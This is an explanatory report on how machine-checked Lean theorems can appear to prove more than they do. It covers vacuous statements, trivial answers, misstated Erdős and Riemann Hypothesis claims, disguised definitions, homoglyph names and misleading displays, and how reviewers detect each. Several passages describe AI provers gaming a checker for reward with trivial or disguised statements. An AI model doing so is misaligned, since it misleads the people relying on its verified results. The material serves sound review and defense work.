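Infinite sums can be harder to notice. The following is also true in Lean:

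```
(∑' p : Nat.Primes, 1 / (p : ℝ)) < 3
```

A proved Lean statement can appear to say that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on, over all the primes, adds up to less than 3. The series grows without limit, so Lean gives it the value 0, which is less than 3. Testing the claim numerically with all primes up to a million would reveal nothing wrong, because the running total first passes 3 at a prime above five million. The remedy is to require a proof that the sum converges, which Mathlib expresses with `Summable`. More generally, a reader should check whether any division, subtraction or infinite sum in a statement could be used where it lacks its ordinary meaning.

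### Answers that repeat the question

Many problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. *Formal Conjectures* handles "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?" with two blanks, both marked `sorry`:

```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

A useful solution might put 42 in the first blank. But a solver could instead put `sInf {n | P n}`, Lean's expression for the smallest member of that set. The theorem then states that the smallest n with property P is the smallest n with property P. To prove it, the solver needs only to show that some n has property P.

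Yes-or-no questions allowed an even emptier answer. The collection first wrote them as `answer(sorry) ↔ P`, where `↔` means "if and only if" and the solver was supposed to replace the blank, `sorry`, with `True` or `False`. A solver could instead fill in P itself, which gives `P ↔ P`, and that is true for any proposition P. The newer format removes the blank and has the solver prove either P or its negation.

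Rewarding a system for passing the checker encourages such answers. When the answer is a number, a program can require it to be written in digits. The line between acceptable and trivial answers is less clear for a question like "Find a formula for the sum of the first n squares", because a formula that merely writes out the sum is formally as good as n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. According to *Formal Conjectures*, judging whether an answer is meaningful still requires mathematicians, or AI systems capable of real mathematical reasoning.

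Separate blanks do prevent one trick. If the problem is `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, Lean determines the type of number only after processing both sides, so the solver could change the question by choosing the answer. The answer is 1 with fractions but 0 with natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0. Declaring beforehand that the answer is a fraction stops this.

### Erdős problem 7

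In March 2026 a contributor submitted a formal statement of Erdős problem 7 to the same collection, as pull request 3422 in its GitHub repository. The problem concerns covering systems, which are finite sets of congruences that together cover every integer. A congruence such as "1 mod 4" covers the integers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and its modulus is 4. Erdős found a covering system whose moduli all differ, consisting of 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 3 mod 8, 7 mod 12 and 23 mod 24.

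He and John Selfridge asked whether the moduli can all be different and odd. According to *Covering systems with odd moduli* (2021), this is arguably the most famous open question about covering systems.

The submitted statement had a solution consisting of one congruence, 0 mod 1. Every integer leaves remainder 0 on division by 1. The modulus 1 is odd, and it differs from all the others because there are no others. A simplified reconstruction, with each congruence written as a pair (remainder, modulus), shows how little a proof needs:

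```
theorem erdos_7 : ∃ S : Finset (ℤ × ℕ),
    (∀ c ∈ S, Odd c.2) ∧
    (∀ c ∈ S, ∀ d ∈ S, c.2 = d.2 → c = d) ∧
    (∀ z : ℤ, ∃ c ∈ S, (c.2 : ℤ) ∣ z - c.1) :=
  ⟨{(0, 1)}, by simp, by simp, by simp⟩
```

The condition after the `Odd` line requires the moduli to be all different, and the last requires the congruences to cover every integer z. (The symbol `∣` means "divides".) Each condition correctly translates part of the question, and all the terms are standard. A reader who saw the name `erdos_7`, a sensible-looking statement and a pass from the checker could easily conclude that someone had solved the problem.

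The statement does not require each modulus to be greater than 1. Mathematicians usually put this requirement in the definition of a covering system, so short versions of the question leave it out. *Covering systems with odd moduli*, which studies a variation that lets one prime repeat, states it by describing the remaining moduli as "distinct, odd, and greater than 1". Someone translating only the short question would not see this condition. The omission looks like an ordinary oversight rather than an attempt to deceive.

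Adding `1 < c.2` closes this gap. To find out whether the repaired statement has others, a reader can remove its conditions one at a time and see what happens:

| Condition removed | What then satisfies the statement |
|---|---|
| Each modulus exceeds 1 | 0 mod 1 |
| The moduli are different | 0 mod 3, 1 mod 3, 2 mod 3 |
| The moduli are odd | Erdős's six congruences |
| The system is finite | The first integer's remainder mod 3, the second's mod 9, the third's mod 27, and so on through a list of all integers |

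Each condition is essential. In Lean, the word `Finset` alone expresses the finiteness condition. Replacing it with `Set`, which permits infinite collections, would make the statement trivial even with the bound on the moduli.

The witness `{(0, 1)}` would have alerted a reader immediately, but it is part of the proof, so anyone who deleted the proof unread would have to think of the number 1 themselves. On 9 March, ryantuck (2026), in *[Example] Apply AI review to Erdos problem 7*, followed up on the submission by telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read a file of review guidelines, list what the formalization still needed, and then make the fixes.

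Leaving out a convention can also make a formal statement trivially false. In Problem 58 of a list by the mathematician Ben Green, A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and the question is whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). Green meant this for large N, but an early Lean version covered every N from 1 up. For N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could therefore disprove the Lean version without showing anything about large N.

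### A sorting program that returns nothing

Software specifications can fail in the same way. A sorting program takes a list and returns it in order, so a natural first specification requires each element of the output to be no larger than those after it. This program meets it:

```
def mySort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
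```

`mySort` returns the empty list for every input, and the empty list is in order because it has no elements to be out of order. The theorem is correct and its name is accurate, but it proves only one of the two properties that a sorting program should have. A reader who knows what sorting means will tend to assume the other, that the output contains the same elements as the input.

Partial repairs to the specification still allow incorrect programs. If it also requires the output to have the right length, the program can return a list of zeros. If it instead requires every element of the input to appear in the output and vice versa, the program can drop duplicates and turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 3]. Adding the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, written `(mySort l).Perm l` in Lean, fixes the specification.

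Proving that the specification allows only one output for each input confirms that nothing is missing. A list of numbers has exactly one rearrangement in increasing order, so any two programs that meet the full specification return the same results. Sorting customers by age would fail this test because two customers of the same age could appear in either order, and someone has to decide whether that matters. The test covers only what the program returns, so a specification can pass it and still allow an extremely slow program.

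### Vacuity detection

Engineers who verify computer hardware met these problems long before AI systems wrote specifications. In model checking, a program examines every possible behaviour of a finite model of a design and reports whether a given property always holds. A typical property is "whenever a request arrives, a grant eventually follows". If a wiring mistake stops all requests from arriving, the property still holds, so the model checker reports success.

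Ilan Beer and colleagues, in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), gave a method for finding properties that hold vacuously, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised it in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). Under their definition, a property holds vacuously in a given model if it holds and has a part that one can replace with any other formula without making the property false.

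Trying every replacement is impractical, so the model checker tries only the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy. If the property holds with that replacement, it holds with any other. In the example, the hardest replacement for "a grant eventually follows" is "false". The property then becomes "whenever a request arrives, something impossible happens", which is true only if no request ever arrives. For a part on the other side of the implication, such as "a request arrives", the hardest replacement is "true". The model checker thus needs one extra run for each elementary part.

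When a property is not vacuous, the extra run fails and produces an example that shows why. In a working design, a request would arrive in this example and a grant would follow, since the original property holds. Beer and colleagues called such an example an interesting witness. An engineer can judge whether it resembles the behaviour the specification was meant to ensure.

The same substitutions work on Lean statements, with a prover in place of the model checker. A model checker with enough time and memory always reaches an answer on a finite model, while a prover may simply give up. Even with a perfect prover, the method would catch only some of the failures described above:

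| Statement | Result of the substitutions |
|---|---|
| Three numbers with sum 5 | Exposed: still provable with "false" as the conclusion |
| Swapped extreme value theorem | Exposed: still provable without continuity |
| Goldbach with "n − 3 is prime" | Partly exposed: still provable without "n is even", though the fault is in another hypothesis |
| Sum over primes below 3 | Missed |
| Erdős problem 7 without "greater than 1" | Missed: replacing any of its conditions with "false" makes it unprovable |
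| `mySort`, returning the empty list | Exposed: still provable with "false" in place of the comparison |
| A "sort" that returns a list of zeros | Missed: the comparison now matters |

The last two rows concern the same inadequate specification. Vacuity detection tests the parts in a specification, so it can't detect a missing requirement. It flags the empty list only because the ordering condition has nothing to apply to.

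A vacuity check that replaces one occurrence at a time can also miss properties with no content. "Whenever p, p" holds in every design. Replacing the first p with "true" gives "always p", and replacing the second with "false" gives "never p". Both fail in a design where p sometimes holds and sometimes doesn't, so each occurrence seems to matter. Replacing both together would reveal the tautology, but the check could no longer simply use the value that makes the property hardest to satisfy, because p appears on both sides of the implication.

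### Theorems that assume other theorems

A conditional theorem takes another result as a hypothesis. Many published theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and they mislead nobody as long as the assumption is as prominent as the conclusion.

Erdős's unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had found a counterexample, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0. Within days, the company Logical Intelligence had used its Aleph Prover to turn the argument into 33,087 lines of Lean. As Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) explains, the proof assumes two textbook theorems that Mathlib lacked. Its logical form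 is:

```
GolodShafarevich → ShafarevichBound → UnitDistanceCounterexample
```

In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes the formalization as precisely the statement that a profound theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove. The company announces at the start of its post that it had formally verified the result, and gives both assumptions, in full and with references, only further down, so a hurried reader could think that Lean had checked everything.

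The usual automatic checks don't correct that impression. `#print axioms` doesn't list assumptions written as hypotheses, because they aren't axioms. Comparator confirms that the proof matches the theorem as stated, assumptions included. People therefore have to read the assumed results as closely as the conclusion. Buzzard did so after Aleph Prover's first attempt and found errors in the assumed results, which the system corrected in a second attempt.

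Omitting one word from the first assumption would make the conditional theorem vacuous. The assumption is that d² < 4r for every *nontrivial* finite group whose number of elements is a power of a prime, where d is the number of generators the group needs and r is, roughly, the number of relations between them. Without "nontrivial", it would also cover the group with a single element, for which d and r are both 0, so it would imply that 0 < 0. Because that is false, 33,087 lines of valid proof would establish nothing about points in the plane. Aleph Prover's early work relied on about 30 outside results, and a similar mistake could have been made in stating any of them.

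Another team avoided unproved assumptions by proving less. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a Lean proof that, for every C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. The proof refutes Erdős's conjecture using only Lean's three standard axioms. The project's description states that the result is weaker than OpenAI's, but trying out numbers would not make this obvious. With C = 1 in the weaker theorem and δ = 0.01 in OpenAI's, the weaker theorem gives the larger bound until log log n passes 100, when n has more than 10⁴² digits.

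On 26 June 2026 Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a complete formalization of the original counterexample with no assumptions beyond the axioms. He steered the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. The result is about 36 times as long as Logical Intelligence's version, but its statement leaves out the two assumed theorems, so a person has less to read.

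## Definitions, notation and names that change what a statement means

A short statement is easier to check than a long one only if its terms mean what they seem to mean. The Flyspeck project, in which Hales and an international team used computers to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, finished in 2014 with a theorem whose conclusion is the single term `the_kepler_conjecture`. To learn what the team proved, a reader has to look up the definition of that term, then the definitions of the terms it uses, and so on.

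### The chain behind a one-line theorem

Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), goes through the formal version, which mentions neither volume nor density. In that version, a set of points gives the centres of spheres of radius 1. The claim is that, for some constant c and every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² of these centres lie within distance r of the origin. Dividing by r³ shows why this amounts to Kepler's claim. If N is the number of centres within distance r, then N/r³ is the total volume of their spheres (N × 4π/3) divided by the volume of a ball of radius r (4πr³/3). The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches 0 as r grows.

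The claim covers only sets of points that satisfy `packing`, which has its own definition. In Lean notation, with `Point` for a point in space, it would be:

```
def packing (S : Set Point) : Prop :=
  ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, u ≠ v → 2 ≤ dist u v
```

The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture correctly requires the centres of the spheres to be at least 2 apart, since spheres of radius 1 would overlap if they were closer. If someone had typed 3 instead, the last line of the project would still be `the_kepler_conjecture`. But the real theorem took about 20 person-years to formalize, while the altered one has a proof that fits in a paragraph. Spheres of radius 1.5 around the centres can't overlap, and if the centres lie in a ball of radius r, these spheres all fit inside a ball of radius r + 1.5. So there are at most (r + 1.5)³/1.5³ centres, which for large r is about 0.30r³, far below the 0.74r³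 that the theorem allows.

Since `packing` is a hypothesis, a stricter definition of it weakens the theorem, whereas a term in the conclusion weakens the theorem when its definition is looser. A reader therefore has to check where each term appears as well as what it means.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, distinguishes "Is it a theorem?" from "What theorem is it?" A machine can check the first, but a reader must answer the second by reading the assumptions, the formal statement and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. The reader can skip definitions that occur only in the proof.

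A program can list every definition that a statement depends on. It starts with the terms in the statement, looks up each one that doesn't come from a trusted library, adds the terms in its definition, and repeats until only library terms remain. Two sets of test problems for AI provers rely on lists like this. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) gives the prover one list of the library definitions that a theorem uses directly, and another of the project's own definitions that it uses directly or through other definitions. *TaoBench* (2026), which tests provers on a textbook's own definitions in place of Mathlib's, has an AI agent collect everything the target theorem depends on. The agent must copy each definition from the source files and never reconstruct one from a summary. A person reading an AI's theorem should also insist on definitions copied from the source files, since an AI that wrote a bad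 definition could also leave it off a list.

Pollack expected that in some "(distant?) future" mathematicians would share accepted formal definitions of all the basic notions and could define new notions in terms of them. Mathlib now provides such definitions for much of mathematics, but research theorems still tend to need a few that it lacks.

### Infinitely many twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs, and mathematicians have worked on it for well over a century. Here is a Lean theorem that seems to settle it:

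```
theorem twin_primes :
    InfinitelyMany fun p => p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  fun _ => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)⟩
```

`Prime` is Mathlib's, so the chain has one entry:

```
def InfinitelyMany (P : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ N, ∃ n, N < n → P n
```

A correct definition would require that for every N, some n is greater than N *and* has property P. This one has an arrow where the "and" (`∧`) should be, so it requires only an n that has property P *if* it is greater than N. Since 0 is never greater than N, it always qualifies, whether or not it has property P. The proof uses n = 0 for every N and contains nothing about primes.

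Someone who suspects the definition can test it on a case with an obvious answer. No number satisfies a property that is always false, so this lemma should be easy:

```
example : ¬ InfinitelyMany (fun _ => False) :=
  fun h => (h 0).elim fun _ hn => hn.2
```

With `∧` in the definition, Lean accepts it. With the arrow, Lean rejects it, and no other proof would work either, since the opposite is now a theorem:

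```
example : InfinitelyMany (fun _ => False) :=
  fun _ => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)⟩
```

The proof is identical to the proof of `twin_primes`. It would work for any property at all.

Proving "There are infinitely many even numbers" would have falsely reassured the reader, because it is provable under both definitions. Only a case that a definition should exclude can show that it is too loose. The best test here is to prove that `InfinitelyMany P` holds exactly when Mathlib's `Set.Infinite` holds for the set of numbers with property P, which would check the definition for every P at once. A new research concept usually has no library counterpart, which leaves the reader with only individual cases to test.

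People who write formal proofs by hand run into such tests by accident. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022) describes a large formalization in set theory. (Forcing is a technique for showing that certain statements can't be proved from the standard axioms.) Its authors sometimes couldn't prove a supposedly trivial lemma because a definition meant something other than they had assumed. For example, restricting a function to a set differs from restricting a relation. They were surprised that they had already proved the neighbouring results with the wrong meaning. So a good deal of successful work can be built on a wrong definition.

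Pollack thought that working out what a formal theorem means is no harder than working out what a theorem in a journal means. This claim is weaker when an AI writes the proof and nobody reads it. A journal's referee also follows the proof, and may notice there that a definition behaves strangely. To find such a problem without reading the proof, a reader has to look for trivial lemmas that fail.

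### Assumptions inside a structure

A structure in Lean groups several pieces of data under one name. It can also contain proofs:

```
structure Ledger where
  credits : ℕ
  debits : ℕ
  balanced : credits = debits

theorem ledger_balances (L : Ledger) : L.credits = L.debits :=
  L.balanced
```

The third field of `Ledger` already requires the accounts to balance, which is the theorem's conclusion. The theorem therefore only restates part of the definition, although it looks like a guarantee about an accounting system.

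The technique itself is legitimate. Mathlib defines a group as a set with an operation and proofs that the operation obeys the group laws, and mathematicians think of groups in much the same way. A software team can also use `Ledger` well, because any code that creates one must include a proof that it balances. The technique becomes a problem when nobody creates an instance of the structure. If a field contains an unproved conjecture, every theorem about the structure is conditional on that conjecture. If the fields contradict each other, every such theorem is vacuous, and `#print axioms` reveals neither problem.

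To check a structure, a reader can print its fields, treat each field that is a proposition as a hypothesis of the theorem, and ask for a concrete example of the structure. For `Ledger`, credits of 5 and debits of 5 are enough. The example also shows that the theorem applies to a real set of books only after someone has proved that they balance.

### Symbols and names that point elsewhere

In the examples so far, the reader could see that an unfamiliar term needed looking up. A statement can also contain a familiar symbol that has acquired a new meaning. Lean decides what `+` means for a given type by searching for an "instance", a declaration that supplies the operation, and a file can add its own:

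```
local instance timesAdd : Add ℕ := ⟨fun a b => a * b⟩

theorem two_plus_three : (2 : ℕ) + 3 = 6 := rfl
```

In this file `+` multiplies, so the theorem is correct. If someone displays the theorem from another file, Lean prints `2 + 3 = 6`, because it shows the same sign whichever instance defines it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives a similar example from ACL2, a proof assistant used for hardware and software. An ACL2 file can include a command, `defttag`, that makes the system accept code on trust and leaves its soundness to the user. The post uses this command to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. It recommends that reviewers treat the code's author as an AI with a tendency to cheat for reward, not as a trustworthy coworker, in response to the possible objection that the proof only works because the plus sign no longer means plus.

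After `local notation "π" => (3 : ℝ)`, a file can contain a proof that `π < 3.1`. Lean replaces notation before it stores a statement, so anyone who displays this theorem from another file sees `3 < 3.1`. Reading that printout instead of the author's text is enough to catch the substitution, though it wouldn't have helped with the redefined `+`.

A project can also reuse a library's name. Mathlib has a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, and nothing stops a project from having one too:

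```
namespace Zeta
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Zeta
```

A namespace is a prefix for names. The full name of the new definition is `Zeta.RiemannHypothesis`, but inside the namespace the author can omit the prefix, and Lean then uses the local definition instead of Mathlib's. A reader who sees only the third line, for instance in a blog post, will probably assume it uses Mathlib's definition.

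Look-alike characters can hide the difference even when the full name is visible:

```
def Nat.Ρrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := True

theorem fermat_prime (n : ℕ) : Nat.Ρrime (2 ^ 2 ^ n + 1) := trivial
```

Fermat guessed that all numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 are prime, but the one for n = 5 is 641 × 6,700,417. A Lean theorem that every such number is `Nat.Ρrime` doesn't contradict this, because the "P" is a Greek capital rho, which makes the name different from `Nat.Prime` and lets it have a different definition. Lean allows Greek letters in names because mathematicians use them often.

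Listing the chain of definitions behind each theorem exposes the new instance, the reused name and the Greek letter. Each theorem appears to use only library terms, so its list of definitions from outside the library should be empty. But a program that sorts definitions by source file will report `timesAdd`, `Zeta.RiemannHypothesis` and the fake `Nat.Prime`. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) makes the general point that a proof with a wrong definition leaves evidence of that definition.

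A statement can still mislead when the list of new definitions is empty. Mathlib includes a topology, the discrete one, under which every function on the real numbers is continuous, and a statement can use it without defining anything new. For a stricter check, the reader can write the intended statement in a trusted file, as comparator requires. Lean will then reject `two_plus_three` as a proof of the ordinary `2 + 3 = 6`. But when the AI has introduced a legitimate new concept, the reader can't write the statement without using the AI's definition.

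An author can also give the name `twin_primes` to any true statement, which is one reason to replace names with numbered labels. The next section discusses experiments relevant to how much names influence readers.

### When the screen shows a different theorem

A reader sees characters on a screen, while a proof checker's kernel works on an internal data structure. Pollack warned that people who don't understand how the two correspond can't believe anything the checker reports, however reliable its kernel. He wanted every checker to have an official syntax that it could both print and read.

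*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, recounts Freek Wiedijk's 2012 argument that a proof assistant should always be able to read the formulas it prints. He called systems that fail this test "Pollack-inconsistent", showed that the proof assistants of the time all failed it to some extent, and outlined how to repair their printing and reading code.

HOL Light, the system behind most of Flyspeck, provides a striking case. It writes `!` for "for all" and `?` for "there exists". Adams created a variable whose name was the string `!y. y`, and proved that some number x equals it, which is trivial. HOL Light displayed the result as

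```
?x. !y. y = x
```

This reads as "there is a number that every number equals". The kernel worked correctly, and the theorem it checked was true.

HOL Light also left out types when it displayed a formula. In a type with only one member, any two members are equal, so `x = y` is a theorem. Displayed without its type, the theorem would appear to mean that any two things are equal. A user's script could also replace HOL Light's display program entirely. Adams reports related problems with irregular or overloaded names in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant, and with ambiguous displays in Coq and Mizar.

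Deleting a definition and reusing its name can make two different constants look the same. *Stateless HOL* (2011) describes a version of HOL Light in which a user can define X, prove a theorem about it, delete the definition and define X again. The system correctly treats the old and new X as different and won't combine theorems about them, but it prints both as `X`. The paper suggests printing something like "obsolete theorem" for a theorem about the old X.

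Adams has since built a small system, HOL Zero, whose display is unambiguous, and offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or its display. As of 2016, the latest flaw on his list was from 2011. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) shows that the Isabelle2025-2 release still drops some type annotations, so an empty list of natural numbers appears as just `[]`. Its aim is to replace earlier informal claims about which annotations a printer must include with precise statements and machine-checked proofs. Lean also fails Wiedijk's standard, because the printed form of `two_plus_three` becomes a false statement when read back in any ordinary file.

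Passing Wiedijk's test isn't sufficient either. Replying to Kubota on an Isabelle mailing list, Adams observed that a system could print "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true". It would read each printed formula back as the original, but every reader would be misled. Adams calls the missing property "faithfulness". Kubota later reproduced this scenario in a checker called R0, where it works only if the user turns on an option for deleting definitions.

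A reader can avoid most display problems by making the system show everything, including types, brackets and instances. Lean has a setting for this. However, the full output is harder to read. In an example from Adams, "if x < y then x ≤ y" takes one line of ordinary HOL Light and six lines when written out in full. For a long definition, the full version could easily cause more mistakes than it prevents.

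### Auditing the Kepler proof

Adams proposed that independent experts audit large formal proofs and assume the authors had bad intent. An auditor would first rerun the project, then export every inference to a second, more trustworthy system, and finally inspect the state of that system. The inspection would cover the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and the whole chain of definitions behind it. The auditor would not need to read the proof scripts.

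To show why reading the scripts is a poor substitute for exporting the proof, Adams printed a page of Flyspeck that he had secretly altered. He had changed an exponent from 2 to 4, which made a lemma false, and exploited a weakness in HOL Light to get it accepted. The trick depended on a harmless-looking function called `eval`, defined in another file, which he doubted an auditor would notice in one of many 5,000-line scripts. The export would have failed at that point and revealed the problem.

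Adams then audited part of Flyspeck himself. Exporting the main text of the proof took about 7 hours, and replaying it took 6 hours in HOL Zero and just over 30 minutes in a second copy of HOL Light. Both showed the same final theorem, and HOL Zero's list of axioms had not grown. Adams read the definitions of `the_kepler_conjecture` and then `packing`, and was satisfied with both. He listed `vec`, `ball`, `dist`, `CARD` and `real_of_num` as still to be examined. He also left aside the theorem's hypotheses, which other parts of the project were supposed to prove, because reading them in full would have been "a mammoth task". He said the audit wasn't independent because he had contributed to Flyspeck.

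The machine did its part of the work in less than a day, but even the person arguing for the human part never finished it. The risk in this case is small because the unexamined terms are basic ones that many HOL Light users rely on. It would be larger for a chain of new definitions that only an AI had used.

Some earlier proof checkers made it harder to audit what a theorem stated. Coqchk, a separate checker for Coq proofs, could print the names of the theorems it had checked but not their statements, so a user could learn that a theorem with a certain name had passed the check without learning what it said.

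### Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Amateurs have long sent mathematicians claimed proofs of it, and some now send Lean files.

In *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025), a thread in the Lean community's chat, someone presented more than 1,000 lines of Lean that supposedly compiled with no `sorry`. Within three and a half hours, David Loeffler replied with three errors. The final claim, whose name ended in `proves_RH`, was a `def` of a proposition, which writes a claim down without proving it. It stated only that certain numbers with real part 1/2 are zeros, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis is that there are no nontrivial zeros elsewhere. The preceding code also contained many added axioms.

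The author acknowledged the problems and posted a new version, supposedly free of axioms and placeholders. Other users found that it mixed two incompatible versions of Lean's syntax, and that the project's settings made the build command do nothing, so a "successful" build meant nothing. Joshua Grosso then found that the main theorem in what seemed to be the latest version had become:

```
theorem zeta_resonator_proves_RH : True := by trivial
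```

He explained that the name has no effect and that `True` is true by definition. A few hours later, other users pointed out that the code contained `admit`, which is another word for `sorry`.

Loeffler at first suspected a deliberate attempt to mislead, because a line near the top could never have compiled in any version of Mathlib. Mario Carneiro wondered whether an AI had written the code, and Loeffler said he had guessed the same. The author denied intending to mislead and admitted rushing the first version. An inexperienced user passing on an AI's output would explain all of this. We can't tell from the thread whether the AI was simply making mistakes or had learned to produce whatever makes complaints stop. The change from a wrong statement to `True` would fit either explanation.

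A second project, which appeared that September in *Request build/review* (2025), looked tidier. Its author said that it built without new axioms or `sorry` and contained a theorem named `RH`. Ruben Van de Velde asked, "What do you claim to have proved, in simple prose?" The author answered only that they wanted to know whether they had missed anything. Robin Arnez then reported that one file didn't compile because its syntax was invalid. He also found that the theorem `RH` was mathematically trivial and didn't apply to the zeta function. One of its hypotheses required a symmetry between s and 1 − s, which the zeta function lacks, since it is 0 at −2 but about 1.202 at 1 − (−2) = 3. A standard modification of the zeta function has this symmetry, so the slip is easy to make. Arnez also found a proposition whose name suggested that the outline of the main proof was available, but which was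 defined as `True`. In files that the project had set aside, he found a false lemma about complex powers and used i raised to the power i to prove its negation.

One such project, *RH_demo_clean*, proves `ERURH_GlobalAssumptions -> RiemannHypothesis`, and its description states repeatedly that the result is conditional. `ERURH_GlobalAssumptions` combines standard facts about the zeta function with further estimates and numerical conditions, and the author offers proofs of three key assumptions for others to check. Someone who saw only the Lean statement would learn that there are assumptions, but would have to read the definition of `ERURH_GlobalAssumptions` to find out how much is assumed.

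In the two threads, experienced users found the decisive faults by reading the final statements and definitions, without working through the arguments. But they knew exactly what the Riemann Hypothesis states and had a vetted version in Mathlib to compare against, advantages that readers of an AI's original theorem would lack.

### How well AI systems write definitions

Research on autoformalization began mostly with competition problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and mathematical reasoning, describes definitions as a newer subject, and a difficult one because their meaning often depends on context. It discusses *Autoformalization in the Wild* (2025), which collected definitions from Wikipedia and machine learning papers and had language models translate them into Isabelle. Many of these definitions refer to objects that a formal library already contains. The study found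 that "definition grounding", connecting such references to the library's own definitions, was fundamental to translating complex material.

If a model refers to a library term that doesn't exist, the file won't compile, so the error is easy to notice and does no harm. The model may instead make up its own version of the term, and the file may then compile even though the definition is faulty. A test that counts only successful compilations would score this harmful error higher than the harmless one.

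Developers now try to prevent the second kind with instructions. *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, tells its AI agents to look for a library term for each property in the original text, read the term's definition, and use it only if that definition, not just its name, matches the property described. The agents must also decide early which kind of number a statement is about, because a statement that uses the wrong kind can pass Lean's type check without being faithful to the original.

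Definitions in research papers often have no direct Lean equivalent. According to *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), predicting how the Lean version must differ from the text is often the most time-consuming part of the work. Even frontier models such as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable often use millions of tokens attempting a literal translation before finding that it is impossible. They then either give up or use millions more on elaborate workarounds.

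Readers should check those workarounds most carefully, but a definition's resemblance to the English doesn't reliably show whether it is correct. Flyspeck's version of the Kepler conjecture replaces densities with a count of points and is correct, while the faulty `InfinitelyMany` follows the ordinary English almost word for word.

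## Experiments on people reading formal specifications and misleading names

Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications, but rarely test the claim. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. None of the papers had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

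### Judging whether a specification is safe

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification that restricted what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could meet the specification. (A specification that no plan can meet is like a theorem whose hypotheses nothing satisfies.) After some practice with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned about 67 cents per correct answer.

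Participants got 45 percent right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan, in effect reading "every permitted plan wins" as "some permitted plan wins".

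People more familiar with formal methods scored only slightly better (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with them were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

The experiment also compared three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version and a decision tree. People preferred the English version, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain the poor results.

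The participants behind the 45 percent figure were new to the task and had to work out what a specification implied for every possible plan. Someone checking a translated theorem mostly has to compare it with a claim they already understand, which should be easier, so the figure doesn't measure how well people read Lean theorems. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over to theorem checking, because it also appears in other experiments.

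### Misconceptions about short formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied much shorter formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a sequence of states with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two of the researchers had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

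The researchers first collected typical mistakes from 90 students, then tested three more groups on translation in both directions. The last group explained their reasoning aloud.

| Group | Errors translating LTL into English | Errors translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing, but even researchers who had used LTL before misread about one formula in seven. In LTL, "Red until Blue" guarantees that the blue light will eventually come on, but about half of the 57 students missed this at least once.

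Another formula required every state with the red light on to be followed by one with it off and then one with it on. Several people wrote that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, just as a circuit that never receives a request satisfies "whenever a request arrives, a grant follows". Greenman and colleagues thought people might have avoided this mistake if they had also been asked to give one sequence of states that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

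The students all came from one course at one university, and none had software to test their answers. The study was designed to catalogue misconceptions, so it doesn't show how much a different wording or layout would have helped.

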